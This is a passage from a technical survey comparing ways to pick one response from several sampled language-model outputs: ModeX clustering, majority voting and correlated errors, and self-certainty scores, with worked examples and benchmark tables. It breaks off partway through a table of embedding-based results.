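
### How ModeX selects a candidate

ModeX, the method of Choi and Li, treats the candidates as points in a graph and links each pair with a weight equal to their similarity. It then looks for a group of candidates with strong links to each other and weak links to the other candidates. The method needs no embedding model and no further calls to the language model.

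1. **Measure similarity.** For each pair of candidates, ModeX lists the single words, the two-word sequences and the three-word sequences in each text. For each of the three lists it computes the Jaccard similarity, the number of items the two texts share divided by the number of different items in both together. The link weight $A_{ij}$ is the sum of the three, so it runs from 0 to 3.
2. **Find the weakest place to cut.** ModeX gives each candidate a number $u_i$ so that similar candidates get similar numbers. The numbers minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2$, subject to adding up to 0 and having squares that add up to 1, which rules out giving every candidate the same number. The solution is the Fiedler vector of the graph, and this way of grouping is a form of spectral clustering. Candidates with $u_i \geq 0$ go on one side and the rest on the other.
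3. **Decide whether the cut is real.** The conductance of the cut is the total weight of the links that cross it, divided by the total link weight of the candidates on one side, taking whichever side has the smaller total. A low value means two well-separated groups.
4. **Keep the larger side and repeat.** If the conductance is below 0.8, ModeX drops the side with fewer candidates and returns to step 2 with the others. If the sides are equal in number, it keeps the one with more link weight. If the conductance is 0.8 or more, it stops cutting.
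5. **Return the centre.** From the remaining cluster, ModeX returns the candidate whose links to the other members have the largest total weight.

In an example with five candidates, A to E, the first three resemble one another, with link weights of 2.0 between A and B, 1.8 between A and C, and 1.6 between B and C. The link between D and E has a weight of 1.8, and each link between the two groups has a weight of 0.3. The first cut separates D and E from the rest. The six links across it have a total weight of 1.8, and the link weights of D and E add up to 2.7 each, so the conductance is 1.8/5.4, or 0.33, and ModeX drops D and E. Any cut among the remaining three isolates one candidate, and all of that candidate's links cross the cut, so the conductance is 1 and ModeX stops. ModeX returns A because it has the largest total link weight of the three, 3.8 against 3.6 for B and 3.4 for C.

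Choi and Li relate the last step to density estimation. If similarity behaves like a standard smoothing function, a candidate's total link weight is proportional to an estimate of how densely the model's outputs lie around it. In that case, ModeX picks a typical text from the most crowded region. An ordinary vote is the special case in which the weight is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise.

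The similarity measure can change the result considerably. When Choi and Li measured similarity with embeddings instead of shared word sequences, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 300 MATH problems dropped from 78.0% to about 71%, no better than a single sample. The gap between the two measures was much smaller on code and summaries. Choi and Li expect embeddings to do better where candidates vary more in vocabulary, and they do not claim that word overlap is better in general.

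### The majority preference

All of these methods favour whatever most candidates have in common, whether or not it is correct, so they pass over an unusual correct answer just as they pass over an unusual mistake. Choi and Li acknowledge that ModeX will reinforce a wrong answer if the model tends to produce it. They regard this as a fault of the model rather than of the selector, but the effect is the same for someone choosing a selector.

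Clustering can also create majorities that a vote over answers would not. Suppose six of ten solutions reach the right answer, three by factoring and three by the general formula, while the other four share one mistake and nearly the same wording. A vote picks the right answer six to four, but a method that groups by wording may form clusters of three, three and four, and choose the wrong one. ModeX's result can depend on the order of the cuts. It keeps the six right solutions if the first cut separates them from the four wrong ones, but if the first cut separates the three factoring solutions, it keeps the other seven, and a second cut may then leave the four wrong ones. A stricter similarity test splits equivalent answers more often, while a looser one merges right and wrong solutions that differ in a single digit.

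Even when answers are grouped perfectly, a wrong one can win the vote if the model repeats the same mistake. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three samples from a Gemini model scored 77.4 on questions about video, slightly below the 78.5 for a single call. The samples shared systematic misreadings, such as counting the same person twice across two shots.

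Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If $n$ candidates for a problem are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the collision index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

the chance that two wrong candidates drawn at random share the same answer. Three equally common wrong answers give about 0.33 in a large pool. The experiment used two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model that can reason before answering or answer directly with the same weights, and drew eight responses per problem on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning also makes the model more accurate, so the problems it still gets wrong could be a special set. Among problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, the index was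 still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

This did not make voting much worse overall, because reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from 37% to 14%. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and 100%, whether or not the model reasoned. Voting is therefore wrong less often for a model that reasons, but when it is wrong, the wrong answer tends to have more votes.

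### Correlated errors

Some papers describe repeated mistakes as a correlation between votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), about a system for a mathematics contest on Kaggle, gives the effective number of votes as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. With $\rho = 0.3$, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of the share of correct votes, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives as $\frac{p(1-p)}{N}(1+(N-1)\rho)$. As N grows, this approaches $p(1-p)\rho$ rather than zero.

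For any single question, candidates drawn from one model with one prompt are independent. They are correlated only across questions, because when one candidate gets a question wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too. Here $\rho$ is the variance of the model's accuracy between questions, divided by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy.

This makes the effective number of votes a poor guide to the final accuracy. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the error of a vote between two answers tends to the probability that circumstances leave each voter right less than half the time. If that never happens, correlated votes still converge on the right answer, but more slowly. The benchmark in the table above has $\rho = 0.22$, and voting accuracy on it tends to 60%. If the model were instead right with probability 0.95 on half the questions and 0.55 on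 the other half, $\rho$ would be almost the same, 0.21, but accuracy would tend to 100%.

*Model Capability Dominates* reports no benefit from making the candidates more varied by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. Using several models doesn't remove the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes, particularly accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the vote probably account for part of the shortfall, and lucky guesses probably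 account for part of the 98.4%.

### Agreement as a sign of being right

The size of a majority is an imperfect guide to whether its answer is correct. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which agreement correlated with correctness, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its samples agreed. Students in a graduate course did those runs without recording the exact model version, so the figure is rough. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of the vote from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement came from the options' position rather than their content.

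*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between the accuracy of a vote and the value of its margin. Two Qwen2.5 models judged which of two responses people preferred, each giving five sampled judgments per pair, on three benchmarks. Compared with judging each pair once in each order and averaging the probabilities, the vote raised the smaller judge's accuracy on MT-Bench from 73.8% to 84.3%, and the larger judge's on RewardBench from 87.4% to 90.9%. But in five of the six settings, agreement was no better than chance at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a right verdict has higher agreement than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. For the smaller judge on MT-Bench, AUROC was 0.41, so wrong verdicts tended to have larger majorities than right ones.

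Five votes between two options can only split 3–2, 4–1 or 5–0, so agreement is a coarse signal, but this does not explain values below 0.5. Badshah and colleagues do not test for a cause, but a simple example shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.85 on 85% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. A single judgment is then right 72% of the time, and a vote of five is right 83% of the time. But only 46% of the right verdicts are unanimous, compared with 87% of the wrong ones, because most of the wrong verdicts come from the pairs on which the judge is always wrong.

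## Self-certainty: picking the most peaked predictions

Self-certainty measures how far a model's next-token distributions were from uniform while it wrote a candidate. Kang and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a selector that needs neither a reward model nor matching answers. Perplexity uses only the probability of the sampled token at each position, while self-certainty uses the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, including the vast majority that the model was very unlikely to write.

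### Definition

The distance from uniform is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let $V$ be the number of tokens in the vocabulary, $U$ the uniform distribution that gives each of them probability $1/V$, and $p_i(j)$ the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. The divergence at that position is

$$\text{KL}(U \parallel p_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{1}{V} \log \frac{1/V}{p_i(j)} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_i(j) - \log V,$$

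and the self-certainty of a candidate with $n$ tokens is the average over its positions:

$$\text{SC}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}(U \parallel p_i).$$

The selector returns the candidate with the highest self-certainty. A candidate would score 0 if the model gave every token the same probability at every step. The score has no upper limit, because a token's probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

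Kang and colleagues also give a cross-entropy form, which leaves out the final $\log V$. It ranks one model's candidates the same way, but its scores are higher by a constant, about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This makes scores hard to compare across papers or models.

One of their examples is a word problem in which a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. A response with the right answer, $64, scored 17.81. Another response, which priced each glass at 60% of the one before, arrived at $12.50 and scored 17.13. The gap of 0.68 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its vocabulary was about half as large for the right response as for the wrong one. A difference in format may explain part of the gap. The right response works through the problem in steps and then repeats the whole solution in the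 requested format, and repeated text is easy to predict.

### Why the improbable tokens dominate

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of logits. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, the softmax gives

$$\log p(j) = z_j - \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k}.$$

The last term is the same for every token, and its usual name is logsumexp. Averaging over the vocabulary turns $z_j$ into the mean logit $\bar{z}$ and leaves logsumexp unchanged. Substituting this into the definition gives

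$$\text{KL}(U \parallel p) = \text{logsumexp}(z) - \bar{z} - \log V.$$

When one token has nearly all the probability, logsumexp is close to the highest logit, so self-certainty at that position is roughly the gap between the highest and average logits, minus a constant.

The earlier example with the text "So long and thanks for" had logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their logsumexp is 2.01, their mean is 0.43 and $\log 4$ is 1.39, so the self-certainty is 0.20. Lowering the last logit from −0.5 to −4.5 raises the self-certainty to 1.12, but the probability of the top token, "all", rises only from 0.44 to 0.48. Nearly all of the increase in self-certainty comes from lowering the probability of a token that was already the least likely.

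The mean gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, $1/V$. In a vocabulary of 100,000, the five or ten tokens that could sensibly come next have at most a ten-thousandth of the total weight. The rest are word fragments, foreign words, punctuation and code that would make no sense there, so the score depends mostly on how little probability the model assigns to them.

Self-certainty at each position depends on the model's whole predicted distribution, regardless of which token the sampler draws. Two candidates that are identical before a position therefore have the same self-certainty there, even if their next tokens differ. A wrong digit can lower the score only by changing later distributions, so a mistake in the last few tokens has little effect. Perplexity uses the probability of the digit itself, so an improbable digit affects it directly, although the effect on the average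 may be small.

### A model torn between two tokens

Entropy is the more familiar measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{j} p(j)\log p(j).$$

Entropy also measures distance from uniform, since $\text{KL}(p \parallel U) = \log V - H(p)$. Self-certainty reverses the order of the two distributions, using $\text{KL}(U \parallel p)$. Entropy weights each token's log-probability by the token's own probability, so improbable tokens have little effect, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally.

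The two can disagree about which of two distributions is more confident. Consider a vocabulary of four tokens and two distributions, A and B:

- A = (0.9, 1/30, 1/30, 1/30)
- B = (0.6, 0.398, 0.001, 0.001)

| Measure | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Entropy in nats (lower is more confident) | 0.435 | 0.687 | A |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 0.813 | 0.518 | A |
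| Self-certainty | 1.19 | 2.43 | B |

Most people would call A the more confident prediction, because one token is clearly the most likely. B splits its probability almost evenly between two tokens, but it has twice the self-certainty because it gives the other two almost no probability. The sum of squared probabilities, which Kang and colleagues also tested as a confidence measure under the name Gini impurity, ranks the two predictions in the same order as entropy.

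Perplexity depends on which token the sampler draws. If it draws the top token, that position alone has a perplexity of 1.11 under A and 1.67 under B. If it draws the second token, the values are 30 and 2.5. Over many draws from the unmodified distribution, the average negative log-probability of the drawn token equals the entropy. Perplexity is therefore closely related to entropy, and self-certainty is less closely related to either.

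A larger vocabulary makes the effect clearer. If one of 100,000 tokens has a logit of 20 and the others have 0, the top token has a probability of 0.9998 and self-certainty is 8.49. If the logit of one other token is also raised to 20, the model is split evenly between two tokens. Entropy rises from almost 0 to 0.70, but self-certainty also rises, to 9.18. Raising the second logit halves the top token's probability, but it also halves the probability of each of the 99,998 others, which together count for far more in the average.

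How often this matters in practice depends on what happens to the improbable tokens when no single token is clearly the most likely. If the model also spreads more probability over the rest of the vocabulary, self-certainty will fall, as it should, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. For example, a choice between "+" and "−" in a line of algebra may decide whether a solution is right, and the model can give both signs similar probabilities while giving almost none to any other token.

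### The argument for using it

Kang and colleagues reason that a uniform distribution represents complete uncertainty, so a prediction further from it should reflect more confidence. They expected the whole distribution to be more informative than the probability of a single sampled token. They compared several measures of distance from uniform and chose this one because it did best in their experiments. The case for self-certainty is therefore mainly empirical, and the A and B example does not refute it.

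Part of their evidence is a plot of scores on Level 4 of MATH. Self-certainty was roughly normally distributed among both correct and incorrect responses, with a higher mean among the correct ones. Responses without an extractable answer, which perplexity tends to favour, had low self-certainty. The plot pools many questions, so some of the separation may come from higher self-certainty on questions that are easy for the model.

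They also argue that an average can reveal mistakes even though most positions in a wrong solution look fine. Reward models that rate a solution step by step usually take the lowest step rating as the overall rating, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a low rating. Kang and colleagues propose that an early error lowers self-certainty at that step and the ones that follow, which would lower the average too. In their quadratic equation example, the later steps of the wrong solution have lower self-certainty than those of the right one, although perplexity is about the same for both.

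The example is weak evidence for this property, which would be an advantage over perplexity if it held generally. The wrong solution factors the equation while the right one uses the general formula, and a model's predictions may be more peaked when it fills in a standard formula. Kang and colleagues add that self-certainty identifies the right solution from the starting token. But the model predicts the first token of both solutions from the question alone, so the two distributions there are identical, and any difference just after that is more likely to reflect the choice of method than an error. A better test would put a mistake into one copy of a solution and compare self-certainty on the later steps with that of the unaltered copy.

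Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Think with Confidence* that averaging confidence over a long response can miss the step where the reasoning broke down, because a few very confident tokens can hide many unsure passages. They instead propose scores based on the least confident stretch or on the end of the response.

In the one direct test of the uniform distribution, Kang and colleagues replaced $U$ with token frequencies, counted from the model's answers to the MATH training questions, with eight answers per question. This gives most of the weight to common tokens and none to tokens that never appeared. With 64 candidates, accuracy on MATH was 56.8% with the token frequencies and 56.5% with the uniform distribution. On GSM8K, it was 86.4% with the token frequencies and 88.6% with the uniform distribution. They recommend the uniform distribution because it worked better when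 applied to a second set of questions. But the MATH result, from a single trial, suggests that a score can do about as well there without weighting the whole vocabulary equally.

### Is it insensitive to length?

The other main claim is that self-certainty does not depend on response length. Of the measures Kang and colleagues tested on LiveBench-Math, including perplexity, all but self-certainty indicated more confidence in longer responses. They conclude that a model cannot raise its self-certainty score by padding a response with meaningless reasoning.

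That conclusion is too strong, because the plot shows only that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not gain from length on those questions. Self-certainty is an average, so predictable filler can raise it, just as it can improve perplexity. For example, if the model adds 50 tokens averaging 20 to a 200-token response averaging 17, the response's score rises to 17.6.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim and use self-certainty as the only reward for training a model. The model writes seven solutions to a problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH-500 without seeing any correct answers. Training that rewards correct answers reached 63.6%. As the model's self-certainty rose, its responses also became significantly longer than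 those of the model rewarded for correctness. This might be because longer working makes the model's later predictions more certain, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, or because longer text scores better for other reasons.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, studied a related score, the average over the 20 most probable tokens at each position. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 16 solutions to each of 200 MATH-500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Among correct solutions, longer ones scored lower on GSM8K (rank correlation −0.50), but length and score were almost unrelated on MATH-500 (−0.08). The GSM8K relation runs in the opposite direction from the one that Kang and colleagues found for perplexity. Shorter solutions were also right more often, and after a correction for length, the score no longer distinguished right solutions from wrong ones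 for the same problem.

### The top-K version

Much of the later work replaces the whole vocabulary with the $K$ most probable tokens. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at position $i$ as

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log p_i(j),$$

with the tokens sorted from most to least probable, and average it over the response. Higher still means more confident. A token with nearly all the probability leaves very little for the other $K-1$, and their large negative logarithms push the score up.

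Fu and colleagues also call this average "self-certainty", but it can rank distributions differently. With $K=2$, the earlier distribution A scores 1.75 and B scores 0.72, so A is now more confident. With $K=3$, A scores 2.30 and B scores 2.78, so B ranks higher again, because its third token has a probability of only 0.001.

Most papers use $K=20$, which is large enough for improbable tokens to dominate the score again. If two tokens have probabilities of almost 0.5 and the next 18 have 10⁻⁷ each, the score is 14.6. If one token has 0.9999 and the next 19 have 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, it is only 11.6. So a split between two tokens can count as certain in this version too. Fu and colleagues' published code uses a default threshold of 17 to cut off uncertain responses. A score of 17 means that the 20 most probable tokens have a geometric mean probability of about 4 in 100 million, so most of them are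 very unlikely to be chosen.

Mallappa found evidence that the top-20 score falls when a model hesitates, by averaging the score around words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which reasoning models write when they reconsider. On MATH-500, the score at the word itself was about 1.3 standard deviations below the solution's average, and it took about 50 tokens to recover. The drop had the same shape in right and wrong solutions.

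At the other extreme, the top-K version wrongly gives very flat distributions a high score. A uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens gives each token a probability of 10⁻⁵, so it scores 11.5. Twenty tokens with probability 0.05 each score only 3.0, although that prediction is far more definite. The full version correctly gives the uniform distribution 0. The top-K score therefore does not measure distance from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, though this rarely matters for a working model, whose top 20 tokens usually hold nearly all the probability.

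The two versions appear in the following work:

- **Full vocabulary.** Kang and colleagues use it to select responses and Zhao and colleagues use it as a training reward. *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) applies it to single steps, by sampling several possible next steps and keeping the one with the highest self-certainty.
- **Top 20.** Fu and colleagues and Mallappa use it to score whole solutions or parts of them. *TERMINATOR* (2026), a method for ending a chain of reasoning early, prefers it to log-probability because it is less noisy. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), on models that take images as well as text, uses it as an approximation to the complete distribution and also calls it self-certainty.
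- **Top 5.** *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses five tokens to save memory on long responses.

The top-20 score is a poor approximation of the full score because it leaves out 99.98% of a 100,000-token vocabulary, and the omitted tokens determine the full score. A result for one version is therefore at most weak evidence about the other.

### What access it takes

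The full version needs every logit at every position, before any top-p filter. A 1,000-token response from a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary involves 100 million logits, but a program doesn't have to store them. By the identity above, it needs only the logsumexp and the mean of the logits at each position, and it can compute both as the model generates the text. For anyone running an open-weight model, this adds very little overhead.

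The top-p filter can cause a silent error. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty*, from a library of uncertainty measures, drops tokens with zero probability and compares the rest with a uniform distribution over only those tokens. This is harmless if the input is the full distribution. But after top-p sampling with p = 0.9, distribution A would keep only its top token and have a self-certainty of exactly 0, the lowest possible value, while B would have 0.02. The library also reverses the sign, so higher values mean less certainty and a selector built on it has to pick the lowest.

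Commercial services give much less. OpenAI provides log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, and support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models, according to its documentation page *Create chat completion*. Twenty are enough for perplexity and the top-20 score but not for full self-certainty. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. They did get some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off in the requests they show, but asking for more than one alternative per position often caused a server error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists no setting that turns reasoning off, and the vendor EvoLink reports that the model rejects requests for log-probabilities.

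Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to get Gemini's log-probabilities for the chosen token and its main alternatives. J_Kvt reported that these worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a question on Google's developer forum. According to a reply there, Gemini 3.X models no longer return them, and this is intended. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* documents an interface to Claude models that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service, but ignores any request for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

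Even where a service returns some log-probabilities, they may not cover the reasoning. Users in the OpenAI thread ask for the log-probabilities of the output text, and Anthropic's compatible interface does not return the model's thinking. A score computed from the visible answer alone would leave out the long reasoning that the published results for reasoning models depend on. So with most of the newest commercial models, users can choose among candidates without a trained judge by counting final answers or comparing texts, but they cannot compute either version of self-certainty.

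## The three selectors on the same candidates

The three selectors can each choose a different candidate from the same pool. In the invented example below, a model answers one question five times: how many ways can five people sit around a circular table if rotations count as the same arrangement? The correct answer is 24. Ignoring rotation gives 120, and treating mirror images as the same arrangement gives 12.

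| Candidate | Final answer | Average log-probability | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none (keeps repeating the question) | −0.10 | 14.2 |
| B | 120 | −0.28 | 16.9 |
| C | 120 | −0.25 | 16.6 |
| D | 24 | −0.33 | 17.3 |
| E | 12 | −0.41 | 16.2 |

Perplexity selects A, because repeated text is easy to predict. The vote selects 120, which has two votes, while 24 and 12 have one each. Self-certainty selects D, the only correct candidate. If A were discarded for having no answer, perplexity would select C, which is also wrong.

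Self-certainty picks a correct candidate here by a margin of 0.4. If B scored 17.5 instead of 16.9, self-certainty would select B, and all three rules would fail even though the pool contains a correct candidate. B's score could rise that much without better reasoning, for instance if B repeated its solution at the end.

Kang and colleagues show a real pool of six responses on which both voting and self-certainty fail. The problem is the one about buying 16 glasses, and the right answer is $64. Three responses give $50, because they charge $5 for the first glass and $3 for each of the other 15. Two give $64 and one gives $12.50. The vote returns $50. Self-certainty returns $12.50, because that response scored 17.13 and the correct responses scored at most 16.94. Self-certainty would have selected the correct response that scored 17.81 in the earlier example, but that response was not in this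 pool. The result on a single question depends heavily on which candidates the model produces, so a fair comparison needs many questions and repeated draws.

### Mathematics and code reasoning

Kang and colleagues compared the selectors using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They drew 64 responses per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, discarded those without an extractable answer, and applied every selector to the same samples. The baseline takes the first response that has an answer. Pass@1 would count a response without one as wrong, so the baseline is slightly harder to beat than Pass@1. Three of the benchmarks test mathematics. The fourth, CRUXEval-O, tests whether the model can predict the output of Python code. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

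| Benchmark | N | First answer | Perplexity | Self-certainty | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 8 | 17.66 | 20.44 | 20.87 | 22.50 |
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.66 | 18.32 | 22.01 | 26.25 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 82.08 | 87.01 | 87.32 | 89.42 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.08 | 87.81 | 88.90 | 90.99 |
| MATH | 8 | 49.08 | 53.34 | 54.63 | 58.60 |
| MATH | 64 | 49.09 | 51.96 | 56.70 | 63.40 |
| CRUXEval-O | 8 | 42.93 | 44.67 | 45.38 | 47.58 |
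| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 42.93 | 45.10 | 45.83 | 50.42 |

In every row, the vote is best, followed by self-certainty, perplexity and the first answer. On all four benchmarks, a vote over eight candidates also beat self-certainty over 32 or 64, so someone who can match final answers would do better to vote over eight than to generate several times as many and pick the most confident. At the larger N, self-certainty's gain over the baseline was about half the vote's gain on MATH and LiveBench-Math, three-quarters on GSM8K, and two-fifths on CRUXEval-O.

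Self-certainty made better use of extra samples than perplexity, whose accuracy fell on LiveBench-Math and MATH as N grew. On LiveBench-Math, Kang and colleagues also tested entropy, Gini impurity and a version of perplexity computed from entropy, with N from 4 to 64. Only self-certainty, the KL measure, kept improving at 32 and 64, while the others levelled off or declined after 16.

Kang and colleagues chose the KL measure partly because of this result and partly because of how it separated responses on MATH, so its results on those two benchmarks may be inflated. GSM8K and CRUXEval-O are cleaner tests. With 64 candidates, self-certainty beat perplexity by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on CRUXEval-O, compared with 4.7 on MATH.

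Reward models did not always beat the vote. On GSM8K with 64 candidates, a reward model that rates each step of a mathematical solution reached 95.15%, well above the vote. On CRUXEval-O it scored 48.61%, below the vote, and another reward model, which rates whole responses, scored 39.62%, below the first-answer baseline. This fits the earlier objection that reward models can be unreliable outside their training data.

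The vote also won with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. Kang and colleagues ran the model once on the Level 3 problems of MATH. With four candidates, self-certainty scored 83.29% and the vote 83.64%. With 64, self-certainty rose only to 84.08%, while the vote reached 87.62%. Kang and colleagues do not conclude that self-certainty is inherently worse, because the two rules use different information. They propose a ranked vote that combines them.

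### Writing code

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with universal self-consistency on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They did not use an ordinary vote because programs have no short answer to count.

| Selector | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 18.14 | 52.12 |
| Greedy decoding | 19.12 | 52.12 |
| Universal self-consistency, N = 8 | 18.99 | 54.48 |
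| Self-certainty, N = 8 | 21.21 | 54.74 |
| Self-certainty, N = 64 | 21.90 | 55.43 |

Self-certainty helped both models, and most of its gain came from the first eight samples. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, universal self-consistency did no better than greedy decoding, but it almost matched self-certainty with the larger Qwen model. Kang and colleagues suggest that the small model was poor at recognising which programs agreed.

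That may not be the whole explanation, because universal self-consistency worked well with the same Llama model on questions with short answers. With eight candidates, it matched self-certainty on GSM8K (87.32% each) and was within 0.03 points of it on MATH. It had trouble with larger pools. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 85.65% with 64 candidates, and on MATH the combined responses were too long for the model's context window in more than a fifth of cases.

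The LiveCodeBench comparison leaves out two obvious competitors: perplexity, which had already helped with Codex, and a vote over the programs' outputs on the same inputs. The results therefore show that self-certainty is usable for code, but not that it is the best untrained rule.

### The ModeX experiments

Choi and Li tested ModeX on summaries, code and mathematics, and included perplexity and self-certainty as baselines. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for all three tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for summaries and mathematics, and CodeLlama-7B-Instruct for code. The test sets were 300 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, the 164 HumanEval coding problems and 300 problems from MATH-500. Every selector chose from 16 candidates. The score for summaries is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The scores for code and mathematics are percentages correct.

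| Selector | Summaries, Qwen | Code, Qwen | Maths, Qwen | Summaries, Llama | Code, CodeLlama | Maths, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single response | 32.95 | 69.89 | 70.98 | 33.97 | 18.29 | 38.75 |
| Perplexity | 34.28 | 73.17 | 78.00 | 34.41 | 33.54 | 48.00 |
| Rule labelled self-certainty | 32.29 | 55.49 | 67.00 | 32.42 | 4.27 | 27.33 |
| Language model as judge | 32.68 | 65.24 | 74.67 | 34.54 | 7.32 | 38.67 |
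| ModeX | 34.28 | 75.61 | 78.00 | 35.79 | 32.32 | 49.33 |
| ModeX-Lite | 35.78 | 78.66 | 75.33 | 35.57 | 29.88 | 45.33 |
| Reward model | 33.46 | – | 82.00 | 35.68 | – | 63.00 |

ModeX-Lite is a version of ModeX that uses less compute by discarding candidates before they are finished. Every 100 tokens, it splits the unfinished responses once and keeps only the most representative group. With 16 candidates, it took 9.1 seconds per summary, compared with 5.5 for a single response and 11.1 for selection with a reward model.

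ModeX beat the average single response in all six columns, but its advantage over perplexity is uncertain. For Qwen, the perplexity and ModeX rows match to two decimal places on mathematics and on all four measures of summary quality. This is probably a copying error, because two rules that chose different programs on the code task are unlikely to tie exactly on everything else. The rules are close in the other columns. ModeX solved four more problems than perplexity on code with Qwen, two fewer on code with CodeLlama, and four more on mathematics with Llama. It led by 1.4 ROUGE points on Llama's summaries.

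The self-certainty row is below the average single response in every column. On code with CodeLlama, it scores 4%, compared with 18% for the average response. The row may not test self-certainty as Kang and colleagues define it, because Choi and Li describe this baseline as choosing the output with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which depends only on the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

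Something besides programming ability must have affected the code scores. CodeLlama's accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points across 16 runs, although chance variation on 164 problems should produce about 3 points. Qwen2.5-32B scored 28% on the same problems, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70%. Formatting may be the cause, since the prompt told the models to put their code after a particular marker. If so, a selector that favours typical responses could gain by avoiding badly formatted ones.

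Results for larger models on MATH-500 look more normal. With eight candidates, ModeX raised accuracy from 72.6% to 77.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 76.2% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-32B. With 16 candidates from GPT-4, it picked correct answers to nine of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics contest, while single responses averaged about six.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, compared ModeX with a vote over final answers on pools of ten responses. Choi and Li had not made this comparison, even though MATH-500 allows it. On GSM8K, the vote scored 78.0% and ModeX 62.6% with Llama-3.2-3B, and 52.8% and 33.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to ModeX's use of full solutions, which share so much text that right and wrong ones look alike. However, they describe ModeX as comparing embeddings, whereas its standard version compares shared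 word sequences. If they ran the embedding version, which Choi and Li had found weaker on mathematics, the comparison understates how well ModeX can perform.

### Agreement between embeddings

Ontalvilla and colleagues provide a better test of self-certainty, because they used the code Kang and colleagues released. They generated 512 responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B at temperature 0.7, without a top-p filter. From these they drew 50 random pools of each size from 4 to 256 and averaged the results. The scores below are for 16 candidates, and "embedding clusters" is their own method. The summaries are of 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, again scored by ROUGE-1.

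| Selector | MATH-500, Llama | MATH-500, Qwen | HumanEval, Llama | HumanEval, Qwen | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.77 | 84.46 | 65.98 | 83.45 | 29.20 | 27.80 |
| Self-certainty | 54.95 | 86.99 | 68.68 | 84.50 | 29.80 | 27.80 |
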